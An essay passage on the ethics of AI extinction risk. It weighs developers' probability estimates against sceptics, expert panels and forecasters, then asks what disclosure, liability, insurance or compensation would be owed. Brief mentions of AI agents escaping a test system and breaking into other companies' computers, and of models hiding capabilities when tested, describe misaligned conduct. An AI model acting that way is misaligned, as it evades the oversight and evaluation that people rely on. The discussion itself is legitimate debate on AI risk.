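A vote on whether to accept a 10% risk of extinction makes sense only if the risk is about 10%. Many critics of Hubinger's estimate dispute it with one or more of three claims: that the true risk is negligible, that nobody can put a meaningful number on it, and that experts disagree too widely for any number to support a complaint. People often treat these claims as interchangeable, but their consequences differ. If the risk is negligible, developers have put the farmer in Ghana in almost no danger, but if it is merely unknown, the danger to her may be great.

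### Reasons to think the danger is negligible

The most influential sceptical essay is *AI as normal technology*, which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They expect people and organisations to stay in control of advanced AI, and more and more jobs to consist of controlling it. They regard superintelligence as "incoherent as usually conceptualized". If they are right, Hubinger's estimate is about something that can't exist in the form he imagines.

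But Narayanan and Kapoor say they are describing the median outcome and have not tried to quantify probabilities. Their forecast does not contradict Hubinger, since someone who puts the chance of extinction somewhat above 10% can still think humanity will probably survive. Their claim about superintelligence does contradict him, but it is a claim about a concept. An AI that could break into any network and design viruses better than any biologist would be dangerous whether or not anyone could define intelligence precisely.

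Newport's doubts are more technical. He explains that an agent is an ordinary program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next step and then carries it out. He thinks the alarming agents belong to a narrow class whose makers have given them hacking tools, removed the model's guardrails, set few limits on their actions and left them running for days without supervision. By contrast, he notes that OpenAI scanned tens of millions of records of coding agents at work and found no high-severity incidents. He also thinks language models are too uneven in their abilities to become superintelligent on their own.

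That is a prediction about where the technology will stop, and it is still advancing. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes leaps within a single year in autonomy, hacking ability and the capacity to speed up AI research. It also cites that year's International AI Safety Report for the view that present systems could not cause humanity to lose control. This is reassuring, but Hubinger's warning was about later systems.

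The researcher Sebastian Benthall approaches the estimates from another direction. One systematic way to think about risk, Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, explains, is to write it as

*R* = *H* × *E* × *V*,

where *H* is the probability of a hazard, *E* the value of what is exposed to it, and *V* how vulnerable that is. In warnings about AI, he complains, only the exposure is reasonably clear, since it is everyone's life. The direct hazard might be an engineered virus or a nuclear war, and AI researchers have no special knowledge of whether either could kill everyone. If such a virus is possible, someone might also invent it without AI, only later.

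This is a good reason not to defer to AI researchers about extinction, but a weaker one for thinking the risk small. The scientist Michael Nielsen argues in *ASI existential risk* (2025) that superintelligence could quickly uncover dangerous technologies that might otherwise have taken centuries, and could put them within reach of people with little skill. His example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult that made sarin gas in the 1990s but used it with limited success. A company that gave such a cult help as good as a brilliant biologist's would raise *H* even if the company never handled a virus. It would also leave other people less time to build defences.

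### Numbers without a method

Forecasters have no past cases to count and no tested theory from which to calculate the risk the way engineers calculate the load a bridge will bear. In a 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that this leaves only subjective judgement, which they considered too unreliable to guide policy. Axios quotes the blunter view that people who offer such figures are "just giving you their gut feeling".

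Nielsen takes the danger seriously but largely agrees about the state of the evidence. He compares it to climate science in the early twentieth century, when Svante Arrhenius and Knut Ångström reached opposite conclusions about human-caused warming because they trusted different toy models. Researchers began to develop satisfactory models only in the 1950s and 1960s. Nielsen writes that arguments about superintelligence are still at the toy-model stage, so well-informed people disagree partly because they need different amounts of evidence to be convinced. His comparison also shows why the lack of a good model is not reassuring, since carbon dioxide trapped heat just as effectively before scientists could calculate how much.

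The science writer Philip Ball thinks the argument should not be about numbers at all. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he complains that journalists assumed the people making the technology must know best and hardly asked where Coxon's and Hubinger's beliefs came from. His main objection is that the AI industry has set the terms of the debate and cultivated a myth of geniuses whose creations nobody else can understand. Ball is right that building a system does not make anyone an expert on extinction, but we can't determine whether the farmer is in danger from who framed the question.

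### What panels of experts have found

The most detailed recent evidence on expert opinion comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries. In a Delphi study, people answer questions anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

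The study covered 24 kinds of AI risk, and experts rated only those they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause in the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that companies and governments would carry on as before, and once assuming that they would take practical, cost-effective precautions. The table gives the average probability of catastrophe for some of the highest-rated risks.

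| Kind of risk | Business as usual | With precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition among developers | 16.6% | 7% |
| AI that pursues the wrong goals | About 17% | 9% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Even with precautions, all 24 had at least a 5% chance.

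These figures give Hubinger less support than they seem to, because the study's catastrophes can be far milder than extinction. An event would qualify if it caused more than a million deaths, a financial loss of more than $100 billion even with no deaths, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy. If the 21.5% were entirely the chance of an event that killed one million people at random, the farmer's chance of dying in it would be about 1 in 37,000 over five years, or 1 in 186,000 a year, which is well within HSE's limit for the public. The real figure could be much higher or lower, because the study does not show how much of the 21.5% comes from larger disasters and how much from purely financial ones. Adding up the 24 risks would not give a probability of extinction either, because they overlap.

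Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts specialise in AI risk rather than forecasting, and that people worried about AI may have been more willing to take part. The researchers described the precautions only briefly, so experts may have imagined different policies. The experts' typical expectations clustered around "substantial" harm. Their sharpest disagreement was about how likely a catastrophe was, and it remained after they had read one another's reasons.

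Forecasters have given much lower figures. In an earlier forecasting tournament that Saeri and colleagues cite, estimates of the chance that AI would kill more than 800 million people by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. They also cite the median estimate among the tournament's AI experts for extinction from AI this century, which was roughly 3%. The tournament's superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting events, gave about 0.4%. But the tournament took place in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and people who are good at predicting elections and oil prices may not be good at predicting extinction.

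Academic AI researchers' estimates seem closer to the developers'. The blogger Scott Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major conferences, most of them academics. It reports that more than half gave at least a 10% chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Some of those outcomes would leave people alive, so differences in wording explain part of the gap between this survey and the superforecasters' estimates, but probably not all of it.

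### Whether talk of extinction serves the industry

Some critics suspect that the high estimates owe more to commercial interest than to evidence. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) contrasts AI companies with tobacco companies. In December 1953, cigarette executives met to discuss findings that could lead the government to curb smoking, and decided to answer that more research was needed. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives instead talk up future dangers so that politicians neglect present ones, such as discrimination and deepfakes. He points out that Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023 but did not observe it. By September, the president of the European Commission was repeating the industry's warning about extinction and praising its voluntary rules.

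Lennard (2026) makes a similar charge in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, naming data centres and AI weapons as the neglected harms. Hubinger's post drew suspicion for the simpler reason that Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. According to Axios, many people saw the post as either a blunder or calculated fear marketing.

Alexander has a good reply to the charge that warnings about AI are self-interested. In 2013, Amodei was already discussing the danger that superintelligence might destroy humanity, when neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed and he did not work in the technology industry. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Most of the academics in the survey had no company to promote. Nielsen also finds self-interest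 too glib an explanation for either side's views. Many worried people have given up fortunes, and sceptics who hope to get rich from AI have an even stronger interest in staying alive.

Some companies may still have exploited the fear. People can sincerely hold a belief and also find it useful, and politicians may have neglected present harms regardless of what anyone intended. But a useful belief can also be true. If the critics proved their charge, the belief of people inside the companies would be weaker evidence of the danger, but the other evidence would be unaffected.

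The comparison with tobacco is more awkward for developers who say that the probabilities are unsettled. Cigarette makers kept selling cigarettes while they called for more research, and a developer that keeps building because nobody can yet measure the danger is following the same strategy.

### Believing in a danger that is not there

Suppose a developer sincerely believes there is a 10% chance of extinction, but the true risk is zero. If the evidence gave good grounds for concern, as it did before the first atomic test, the developer can still have wronged people by going ahead without adequate justification.

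If the evidence showed all along that the danger was negligible, the developer is like someone who plays Russian roulette with a toy gun, believing it is loaded. The developer has put nobody at risk, but it has given everyone a strong reason not to trust it with anything dangerous.

Kumar's account might support a stronger verdict, because he holds that people wrong others by failing to give their lives due weight. A developer that believes it is gambling with the farmer's life, and goes ahead, has failed in this way even if its belief is foolish. But suppose a man sticks pins in a doll because he thinks there is a 10% chance that this will kill his neighbour. The neighbour has reason to avoid him and perhaps to expect an apology, but it would be odd to say that the man had endangered him. A sceptic who is certain that AI is harmless should think of Hubinger's employer in much the same way.

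Few sceptics have grounds to be that certain. AI agents have escaped from a test system and broken into other companies' computers, and many researchers with no commercial stake in AI take the danger seriously. The real dispute is about how high a probability the evidence supports, so it is important to know how to handle conflicting estimates.

### Which estimate should govern

Suppose that serious estimates of the chance of extinction over ten years range from 0.1% to 25%. The lowest would just meet HSE's limit for the public, and the highest would be almost 300 times that limit. A developer has a motive to choose a low estimate, and an opponent has a motive to choose a high one.

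The standard way to handle uncertainty about a probability is to average the estimates, weighted by how likely each is to be right. A developer that gives the optimists a nine in ten chance of being right should treat the risk as

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 25% = 2.59%.

Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean of the odds, which prevents one very high estimate from dominating.

| Way of combining 0.1% and 25% | Chance over ten years | Yearly chance compared with HSE's limit |
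|---|---|---|
| Take the lowest | 0.1% | Equal |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 1.8% | 18 times |
| Nine parts low, one part high | 2.6% | 26 times |
| Equal weights | 12.6% | About 130 times |
| Take the highest | 25% | About 280 times |

Even if the optimists' figure were zero instead of 0.1%, a developer would have to be 99.6% sure of it to bring the weighted average down to HSE's limit of 0.1%, because a 0.4% chance that the true figure is 25% contributes that much by itself. Disagreement among experts is a poor basis for such confidence. A developer can cite the disagreement as a reason to doubt Hubinger's 10%, but it is a stronger reason to doubt that the risk is tolerable.

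Always taking the highest estimate would also be a mistake, since it would let the most frightened person decide. Kokotajlo, according to Alexander, puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%. Averaging can also be abused, because anyone can raise the average by inventing a new disaster. An estimate should count only if an informed person with no stake in the outcome would take the reasons for it seriously. This test excludes the estimate from the man with the doll, but not those from Hubinger or the superforecasters.

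Caution can also do harm. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, summarizes them as arguing that drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligence would make things worse if AI is a normal technology, and that it would be better to make society more resilient. This is a fair objection to some policies, but it doesn't entitle a developer to assume the lowest estimate when deciding what risks to impose on others.

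### The dilemma about sincerity

The statements of September 2026 left Anthropic open to the charge of recklessness if its researchers meant what they said, and of deceiving the public if they didn't. The title of Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* sums up the charge of recklessness.

Newport assumes that the researchers are sincere and finds this all the more alarming. He writes that they say they are building "what they believe to be a weapon of mass destruction" and that they probably can't avoid deploying it by accident. He guesses that they are driven by a quasi-religious faith in a superintelligence that will either heal the world or destroy it. He also thinks stopping would cost little. Most customers don't need unsupervised agents with hacking tools, so Anthropic and OpenAI could give them up with almost no effect on their projected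 revenue.

If developers would lose that little by stopping, they have hardly any excuse for continuing. But the companies seem to regard powerful agents as central to their plans, and Anthropic's own staff already rely on them. Newport also overstates his case when he says the researchers declared no interest in stopping. Neither Hubinger nor Marks said so in the posts he quotes, and Anthropic had already offered to pause if its rivals did.

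A researcher whose 10% honestly means only that he can't rule extinction out is still aware of a substantial risk, which is enough for recklessness. The Model Penal Code presumes recklessness when someone knowingly points a firearm at another person, whether or not he believed it was loaded. In an analogy from Axios, Boeing's head of safety tells passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing doesn't know how to make it safe. It would hardly help him to explain that the number only expressed how unsure he was.

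Uncertainty thus answers the charge of deceit but not of recklessness. To answer the second, a developer needs a justification, such as good evidence that the danger would be greater without its involvement. The dilemma leaves out this possibility, so it can't replace an argument that developers' justifications fail. It does show that a company is inconsistent if it treats the danger as real when asking governments for help but as speculation when asked to stop.

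A company's statements also come from different people, so Hubinger might be sincere while a colleague in marketing is calculating. If Altman believes the odds are "very low", as he says, he is neither reckless nor deceitful, though he could still be negligent.

### Who has to prove what

Häggström's rule that developers must show the risk is small before they deploy a model has an unusually clear precedent in the work on whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. The fear was that the explosion would heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse, which would release energy, heat the surrounding air and spread the reaction around the planet. Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind" (Inside Science, *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*). The novelist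 Pearl Buck, who interviewed him in 1959, reported that he would have stopped if the chance of ignition had exceeded about three in a million. Hubinger's 10% is more than 30,000 times as high.

In August 1946 Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the calculation. The reaction can spread only if each newly heated region gains energy faster than it loses it. They therefore compared the energy that fusing nitrogen would release with the energy that hot electrons would radiate away. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react at such temperatures, so they deliberately exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure. Even when they assumed that nuclei reacted about as often as their size allowed, the losses exceeded the gains. The margin narrowed to a factor of about 1.6 at extreme temperatures, but only bombs far larger than any then under consideration could heat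 enough air to those temperatures.

"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs", a 1946 Los Alamos report, called for further work because its argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. In 1979 two physicists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory showed that no bomb could set off a self-spreading nuclear reaction in the Earth's air or oceans.

The timing is less reassuring, because the first atomic test took place thirteen months before the date on the report. Physicists had made earlier calculations, but Teller wrote in October 1945 that the risks had been greater at the first test because their conclusions then relied on longer extrapolations from known facts. Before the underwater tests of 1946, the physicist Percy Bridgman, who admitted he was no expert on nuclear reactions, objected to the reasoning that would justify "even the slightest risk of such a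 colossal catastrophe".

Konopinski and his colleagues could allow for a quantity they had not measured because they knew from physics which quantities mattered. Nobody has a comparable theory of superintelligence, so AI developers have no such calculation and test their models instead. Häggström gives two reasons why testing can't establish safety. No finite set of tests covers every situation a model will meet after release. A model clever enough to be dangerous may also recognise a test and hide what it can do, so testers can trust the results only if they already know that the model isn't deceiving them.

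One objection is that such a burden of proof would have stopped most new technology. Nobody could have proved in 1830 that railways would never lead to disaster. Societies have mostly let people innovate and dealt with problems as they arose, and Nielsen accepts that this has worked for thousands of inventions. If no possible evidence could satisfy Häggström's rule, it would amount to a ban.

This objection defeats a rule that demands proof of perfect safety. It is much weaker against a rule that applies only when there is credible reason to fear a catastrophe, and that requires stronger evidence of safety the worse the catastrophe would be. Drug makers must show that a medicine is acceptably safe before they sell it, and new medicines still reach patients. Under the second rule, railway builders would have had nothing to prove about extinction, because nobody had reason to expect it. Dealing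 with problems as they arise works only if people survive the first one. But a fair rule would have to specify what evidence is enough, or developers could never satisfy it however safe their models were.

The burden of showing that a technology is safe is separate from the burden of showing that someone has committed a wrong, which normally falls on the accuser. But if developers owe people evidence of safety before exposing them to a possible catastrophe, the accuser needs to prove only that the developers went ahead without that evidence. Similarly, if a landlord never inspects the lift, tenants can complain without showing that the cable is frayed.

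### A duty to find out

People who fear AI and people who doubt the danger agree more on the need to investigate than on the probabilities. Nielsen thinks that anyone working on highly capable AI has a moral obligation to investigate the risk "with deep seriousness", and to act on it even if short-term interests suffer. Narayanan and Kapoor want policy to make reducing uncertainty a leading aim. The security experts in Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* think the incidents on record call for tighter oversight rather than panic.

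How much evidence of danger triggers the duty is open to dispute. According to *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, a technology that humanity might not survive is enough to require urgent investigation and precautions. A reader commenting on *the basic argument for ai safety* objects that superintelligence is very unlikely to arrive in any given decade. That would be a sensible starting point for a decade chosen at random, but it is much less so for one in which several of the world's richest companies are trying to build superintelligence and already use AI to help.

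The duty falls most heavily on developers, who control the models and have the money to study them. The Delphi experts also assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments. They judged users and the wider public most vulnerable.

A developer may answer that it has to build more powerful models to find out whether they are dangerous. This is plausible for models slightly more capable than existing ones, provided that the developer studies them under strict containment and waits for the results. But the Manhattan Project's physicists could study on paper whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere. If the only way to learn whether a system would kill everyone is to build it, curiosity can't justify building it.

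A company that profits from continuing also has a motive not to investigate thoroughly, or to keep quiet about what it finds. The duty to investigate therefore comes with a duty to disclose the reasoning as well as the result. Neither the farmer nor her government can weigh Hubinger's "over 10%" against Altman's "very low" without knowing what each estimate is based on.

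## What repair or compensation would be owed now

If developers wrong the farmer in Ghana by giving her a serious chance of death, it would be odd for them to offer her money and carry on as before. She could fairly ask them to stop first. Simons (1992), in *Jules Coleman and Corrective Justice in Tort Law*, treats the duty to avoid faulty conduct as primary. The duties to pay for a risk one has created or to obey a court order to end it are secondary, and arise when someone has failed in the primary duty.

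For AI, this suggests that developers should first stop or reduce the risk to a level they can justify, then tell people about the danger they have faced, and then make amends. Some contractualists also put precautions before payment. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) cites Yunmeng Cai's argument that people can reasonably reject a risk if a lower one would have brought a similar benefit. An airline should therefore inspect its planes before it sets money aside for people who might be hit by falling parts.

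Disclosure should come before payment because people can't claim compensation for a danger they have never heard of, or judge whether an offer is fair. It is also the quickest duty to perform. A company that thinks stopping alone would be useless can still publish its estimate of the risk, and the reasons for it, this week.

Stopping would cost developers a great deal, and they might ask the public to compensate them. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick argued that people sometimes owe such compensation. An epileptic might drive all his life without hurting anyone, so the people who ban him from driving for their own safety should help pay for his taxis. But Nozick thought that a woman owes nothing to a man she stops from playing Russian roulette on her, and that neighbours owe nothing to a manufacturer who has to give up an especially dangerous process but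 has other profitable work. Developers are more like the manufacturer, since they could still sell AI that doesn't carry the danger.

### Why payment cannot wait for the disaster

Courts normally make people pay for accidents after they happen. McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, thinks people have a right against all risks, yet he can explain why most risks never lead to a payment. He describes two ways to compensate someone for a one in ten chance of losing $100. Under the Direct Payment Rule, she receives $10 straight away, and under the Natural Lottery Rule, she is guaranteed the full $100 if the loss occurs. Either leaves her prospects as good as they were.

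A guarantee to compensate anyone who is hurt is usually far more practical than paying people for each risk. If each of a driver's trips has a 1 in 10,000 chance of hurting someone, paying for every trip would take about ten thousand times as many payments as paying only for injuries. The driver would also have to find out who had been near his car and how much danger each of them had faced. With a guarantee, nobody needs to know the probability. On McCarthy's view, a careful driver who never hurts anyone has given pedestrians what he owes them as long as he would have paid if he had hurt someone.

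The guarantee would be worthless after extinction, because there would be no company to pay it, no farmer or heir to receive it and no court to enforce it. Handfield and Pisciotta discuss a milder version of the problem, taken from McCarthy, in which scientists accidentally expose a hospital visitor to radiation that slightly raises her chance of an incurable cancer. If she has to wait for compensation until she falls ill, no sum is likely to make up for her death. Handfield and Pisciotta suggest that the scientists could instead immediately pay her whatever would have persuaded her to accept the exposure beforehand.

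Nozick describes how people could benefit while alive from compensation for their deaths. A person could sell the right to the payment to a company that buys many such rights, and spend the money now. But nobody would buy a right to a payment that is due only if everyone dies.

A common fund would have the same problem. Handfield and Pisciotta imagine ten drivers, each with a 5% chance of injuring each of the others. If an injury costs $200, each driver owes $10 for each of the nine people he endangers, and the money goes to whoever gets hurt. They compare this to the risk pool Schroeder proposed in *Corrective Justice and Liability for Increasing Risks* (1990). A pool against extinction could collect contributions for decades, but it would never pay a claim because no one would be left to receive the money.

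The remaining option is ex ante compensation, which people receive for being at risk whether or not any harm follows. Unlike the guarantee, it requires someone to estimate the probability of harm. If serious estimates run from 0.1% to 25% over ten years, the compensation owed under the highest estimate is at least 250 times that owed under the lowest.

### Whether risk alone creates a debt

Nozick says a society can ban a risky act, allow it if the person doing it compensates anyone he hurts, or allow it if he compensates everyone he puts at risk. He thinks the last option is the fairest but would be enormously cumbersome. He adds that if nothing can make up for death, paying everyone who bears the risk of it might be the next best thing.

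If only actual harm counts, developers owe the farmer nothing yet. Goldberg and Zipursky defend that rule for damages in *Unrealized Torts*, but they accept one kind of relief before anyone is hurt. People who may fall ill after exposure to something harmful sometimes ask courts to make the company responsible pay for regular medical checks. Goldberg and Zipursky regard this as court-ordered funding of treatment rather than damages. By analogy, a court or regulator could make developers fund independent monitoring of their models without deciding whether risk is itself an injury.

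Endörfer objects to paying in advance for a different reason. He imagines Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies but lives under a flight path and has a one in a million chance of injury from falling debris. The airlines could give everyone in Jeb's position $0.50, or give $500,000 to anyone the debris hits. The two schemes have the same expected value, but if Jeb loses an arm, it would be callous to tell him that the fifty cents had already compensated him.

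After an extinction, no one like Jeb would be left to turn away, so this objection does not count against paying people in advance for that risk. It would apply to a disaster with survivors, where a developer that had sent everyone $10 would still owe a great deal to anyone its models had injured.

### A price for the risk

Economists price small risks of death using the value of a statistical life. If 10,000 workers each accept $1,000 a year to do a job that will probably kill one of them, their employer is paying $10 million for one expected death. American regulators use roughly this value. Jones's figure of $250,000 for a year of life gives the same total for someone with forty years left.

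As an illustration, the table applies a value of $10 million to everyone alive.

| Yearly risk of death | Payment per person per year | Total for 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05% (10% over ten years) | $105,000 | $840 trillion |
| 1 in 10,000 (HSE's limit for the public) | $1,000 | $8 trillion |
| 1 in a million | $10 | $80 billion |

The world produces about $120 trillion of goods and services a year, and compensation for a 1.05% risk would be about seven times that. Spending the world's entire output on compensation would cover a yearly risk of only about 1 in 670. Compensation for a risk of 1 in a million would be less than the yearly profit of the largest technology companies.

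The figure of $105,000 may be too low, because prices for small risks don't scale up reliably. Someone who accepts $10 for a one in a million chance of death might not accept $5 million for a 50% chance, and many people would not accept certain death for any sum. The calculation also leaves out whatever people gain from AI, which would reduce the amount owed.

Using a single value for everyone is controversial too. Economists usually find that the value of a statistical life rises with income, since richer people can pay more to avoid danger. The $10 million figure is about 110 times American output per person. If every country used the same multiple of its own output per person, each person's payment for a 1.05% risk would be a little more than a year's income. The total would fall to about $140 trillion, still more than the world produces in a year. The average American would receive about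 $105,000 a year, and a farmer who earns $1,500 would receive about $1,700 for the same risk.

It seems fairer to pay people equally for equal danger, or to pay more to those who stand to gain least from AI, than to pay the farmer less because she is poor. The case for paying her less is that she would have to work for seventy years to earn $105,000 and might gladly accept much less. If compensation only has to leave her no worse off by her own standards, a smaller sum could be enough. But she would accept it mainly because she can't afford to spend much on safety, not because she places little value on her life. Compensation that rises with income also gives a company a reason to put a dirty factory near poor people. A company can't shift the risk of extinction onto the poor in this way, since everyone bears the same risk, so paying them less would only send more of the money to the rich.

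### A bill that nobody can pay

Perhaps developers should not be allowed to impose a risk if they can't compensate the people who bear it. Nozick notes that a rule allowing an act only if the agent pays compensation in effect forbids the act when nobody could ever pay. He also suggests that a polluting activity should continue only if the people who benefit would pay enough to compensate the people it harms, and that they should then actually pay. A developer could answer that superintelligence might be worth more than $840 trillion a year to its beneficiaries, but the beneficiaries can't pay the farmer today with wealth that doesn't exist yet.

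The absurd size of the bill might instead show that money is the wrong measure. People could not spend $840 trillion a year, because there would not be enough goods to buy. Money also does less for the farmer than for the hospital visitor. The visitor could leave her payment to her children, but if AI kills the farmer, it kills the farmer's children too.

This second interpretation doesn't help developers much. When no price makes sense for something, the usual conclusion is that nobody may take it without permission. If the risk is 1 in a million, however, the price is a much more reasonable $10 per person, and regulators already use similar prices. The main difficulty would then be getting the money to everyone. Nozick points out that if a polluter imposes a cost of twenty cents on every American, nobody will find it worthwhile to sue, however large the total. He suggests that law firms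 could sue on the public's behalf and keep whatever people don't claim. No court could hear such a claim from the whole world, so an international fund would have to replace the lawsuit.

### Liability and insurance

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Gabriel Weil accepts that compensation would not be feasible after a true catastrophe. He proposes that courts make developers pay for the risk earlier, through punitive damages (payments beyond the victim's loss). In a post for LawAI, a legal research institute, he explains that courts would award these damages after near misses. These are accidents whose victims a company can compensate, but they are associated with a danger too large to insure.

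Suppose an AI agent breaks into a company's computers and does $1 million of damage, and a court finds that the developer's conduct carried a 1 in 10 million chance of extinction. At $10 million a life, the expected loss of life comes to $8 billion. An American court could not award anywhere near that much today, because the Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should seldom reach ten times the victim's loss. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil calls for looser limits on punitive damages and for strict liability, which would make developers pay even when no one has proved negligence.

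Such damages might deter developers, but they would not repair the wrong to everyone else at risk. The company with the damaged computers would normally receive the $8 billion, and the farmer would get nothing. The scheme also handles a catastrophe poorly if no smaller accident is likely to come first, as Weil acknowledges. In a comment on the same proposal, he concedes that companies might work to eliminate warning accidents without doing much about the catastrophic risk. He wants the formula for damages to give heavy weight to how much preventing that kind of accident would also reduce the catastrophic risk.

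Weil would also make developers buy liability insurance, with requirements that rise with the potential danger of their models, according to the listing for a talk he gave in February (Harvard College, 2026). An insurer that might lose billions has a reason to inspect its customers, and a company that can't find cover at any price learns that insurers consider its plans too risky. Survivors of a serious accident would also be more likely to be paid what they were owed. Cover for extinction would be useless, because an insurer would never have to pay a claim and could sell it for almost nothing. The low premium would wrongly suggest that the risk was small.

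### Shares in the companies

In 2026 politicians and developers proposed ways for the public to own part of the AI industry. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in June that would make leading AI companies transfer half their stock to an American wealth fund. The fund would pay dividends and support housing and other public needs, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses* (Tilo, 2026) reports that most Americans polled in July backed the stock transfer.

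President Trump told reporters on 5 June that he was interested in government stakes that would make the public partners in AI companies, as 鲍 reports in *美国版“AI全民红利”？*. OpenAI had called for a public wealth fund in April, and has reportedly offered 1% to 5% of its equity to start one (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*). In August, the British MP Liam Byrne argued for a National AI Dividend Fund in *A Piece of the Machine* (2026).

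Cameron (2026) estimates in *Silicon Valley Socialism* that Sanders's fund would hold about $7 trillion. If it paid out 4% a year, each American would receive about $820. Valuing a life at $10 million, that would compensate for a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 12,000. This is close to HSE's limit for the public but far below the average of 1 in 95 that Hubinger's estimate implies. If the same payout were shared among everyone in the world, each person would receive $35, enough to compensate for a risk of about 1 in 290,000.

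None of these sponsors presents the money as compensation for risk. Sanders argues that AI's wealth must benefit all of humanity because AI draws on humanity's collective knowledge, but his fund would benefit only Americans. The farmer contributed as much to that knowledge as most Americans did and bears the same risk, yet she would receive nothing.

Public ownership could also make the risk harder to reduce. Sanders cites Alaska's fund, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth and so gives them a reason to favour drilling. Voters who received AI dividends would likewise lose money if developers paused, and a government that owned half the industry would be regulating its own investment. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may see such a fund partly as insurance against regulation. To compensate people without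 giving them a financial reason to favour risky development, the fund would have to hold shares without voting for faster development and keep paying dividends during a pause.

### Safety work, evaluators and a public risk statement

Nozick thinks an airport might pay to soundproof nearby houses and then compensate the owners for any value their homes still lose to noise. A developer's safety research is like the soundproofing. It can reduce what the company will owe in future, but it does not make up for risks people have already faced, just as a driver who repairs his brakes has not compensated the people he endangered last week. Safety work counts even less as amends if customers would have paid for it anyway because it makes a model more reliable.

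Outside evaluators, to whom Anthropic has given access, can find dangers that a company has missed or would rather not see. They also give people at risk a little more control if they can publish their findings without the company's permission. Developers should pay for this work, as defendants do when courts order medical checks. But it would be better for a public body to collect the money and choose the evaluators, because a developer may stop hiring an evaluator that finds too many problems.

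Disclosure is the cheapest remedy and the only one that directly addresses the complaint that nobody told the farmer. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) notes that the modern prospectus developed after the railway manias to tell investors what could go wrong for them. He proposes that Anthropic add a "Public Risk Statement" on what its products could cost everyone else. As a Delaware public benefit corporation, Anthropic must already report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct materially affects. Chakravorti says these reports describe effort rather than results.

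Chakravorti focuses mostly on harms that have already happened. With Oxfam, he has compiled a register of 103 AI risks, and his examples include a fraud algorithm that wrongly flagged someone in the Netherlands and a Polish doctor whose skills declined from relying on AI. But a company could cover extinction in the same document by publishing its estimate of the probability, the reasoning behind it, the period it covers, the strongest internal disagreement, and the level at which the company would stop.

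Companies have a reason not to be candid about AI risk. Anthropic warned investors that its public statements on the subject "may be used against us in litigation". If only honest companies face lawsuits over what they publish, the others will keep quiet. A legal duty on every developer to publish the same information would remove much of the disadvantage of being honest. People need this information to know what compensation to ask for, although publishing it would not itself compensate anyone.

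### Whether benefits can count as payment

Developers could say that they already compensate people, since hundreds of millions use their chatbots for free. Nozick thinks that someone who throws books into people's houses is owed no money for them, because giving people things they didn't ask for doesn't create a debt. Similarly, someone who uses a free chatbot is not obliged to accept a risk in return.

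The chatbot may still count towards what the developer owes her. Nozick defines full compensation as leaving someone no worse off than she would have been without the agent's act, and a useful product is a benefit. But the chatbot can't compensate the farmer, who has no internet connection. It is also weak compensation for building more dangerous systems if a company could provide the same chatbot without building them.

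Possible future benefits are harder to count as compensation. If AI has a good chance of curing malaria in the farmer's village, her prospects are better today, but she can't make anyone deliver a benefit that a company has merely predicted. A binding promise would be worth more. In 2020 researchers at Oxford proposed a "windfall clause", under which AI companies would commit in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits.

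Such a promise pays out only if the company succeeds, whereas insurance usually pays out after a loss. Nobody can receive anything after an extinction, though, so any compensation must reach people either beforehand or in a future where they survive. A promise of money in that future can therefore improve the farmer's prospects now, if she has a legal right to the money and the company can't abandon the promise when it becomes expensive.

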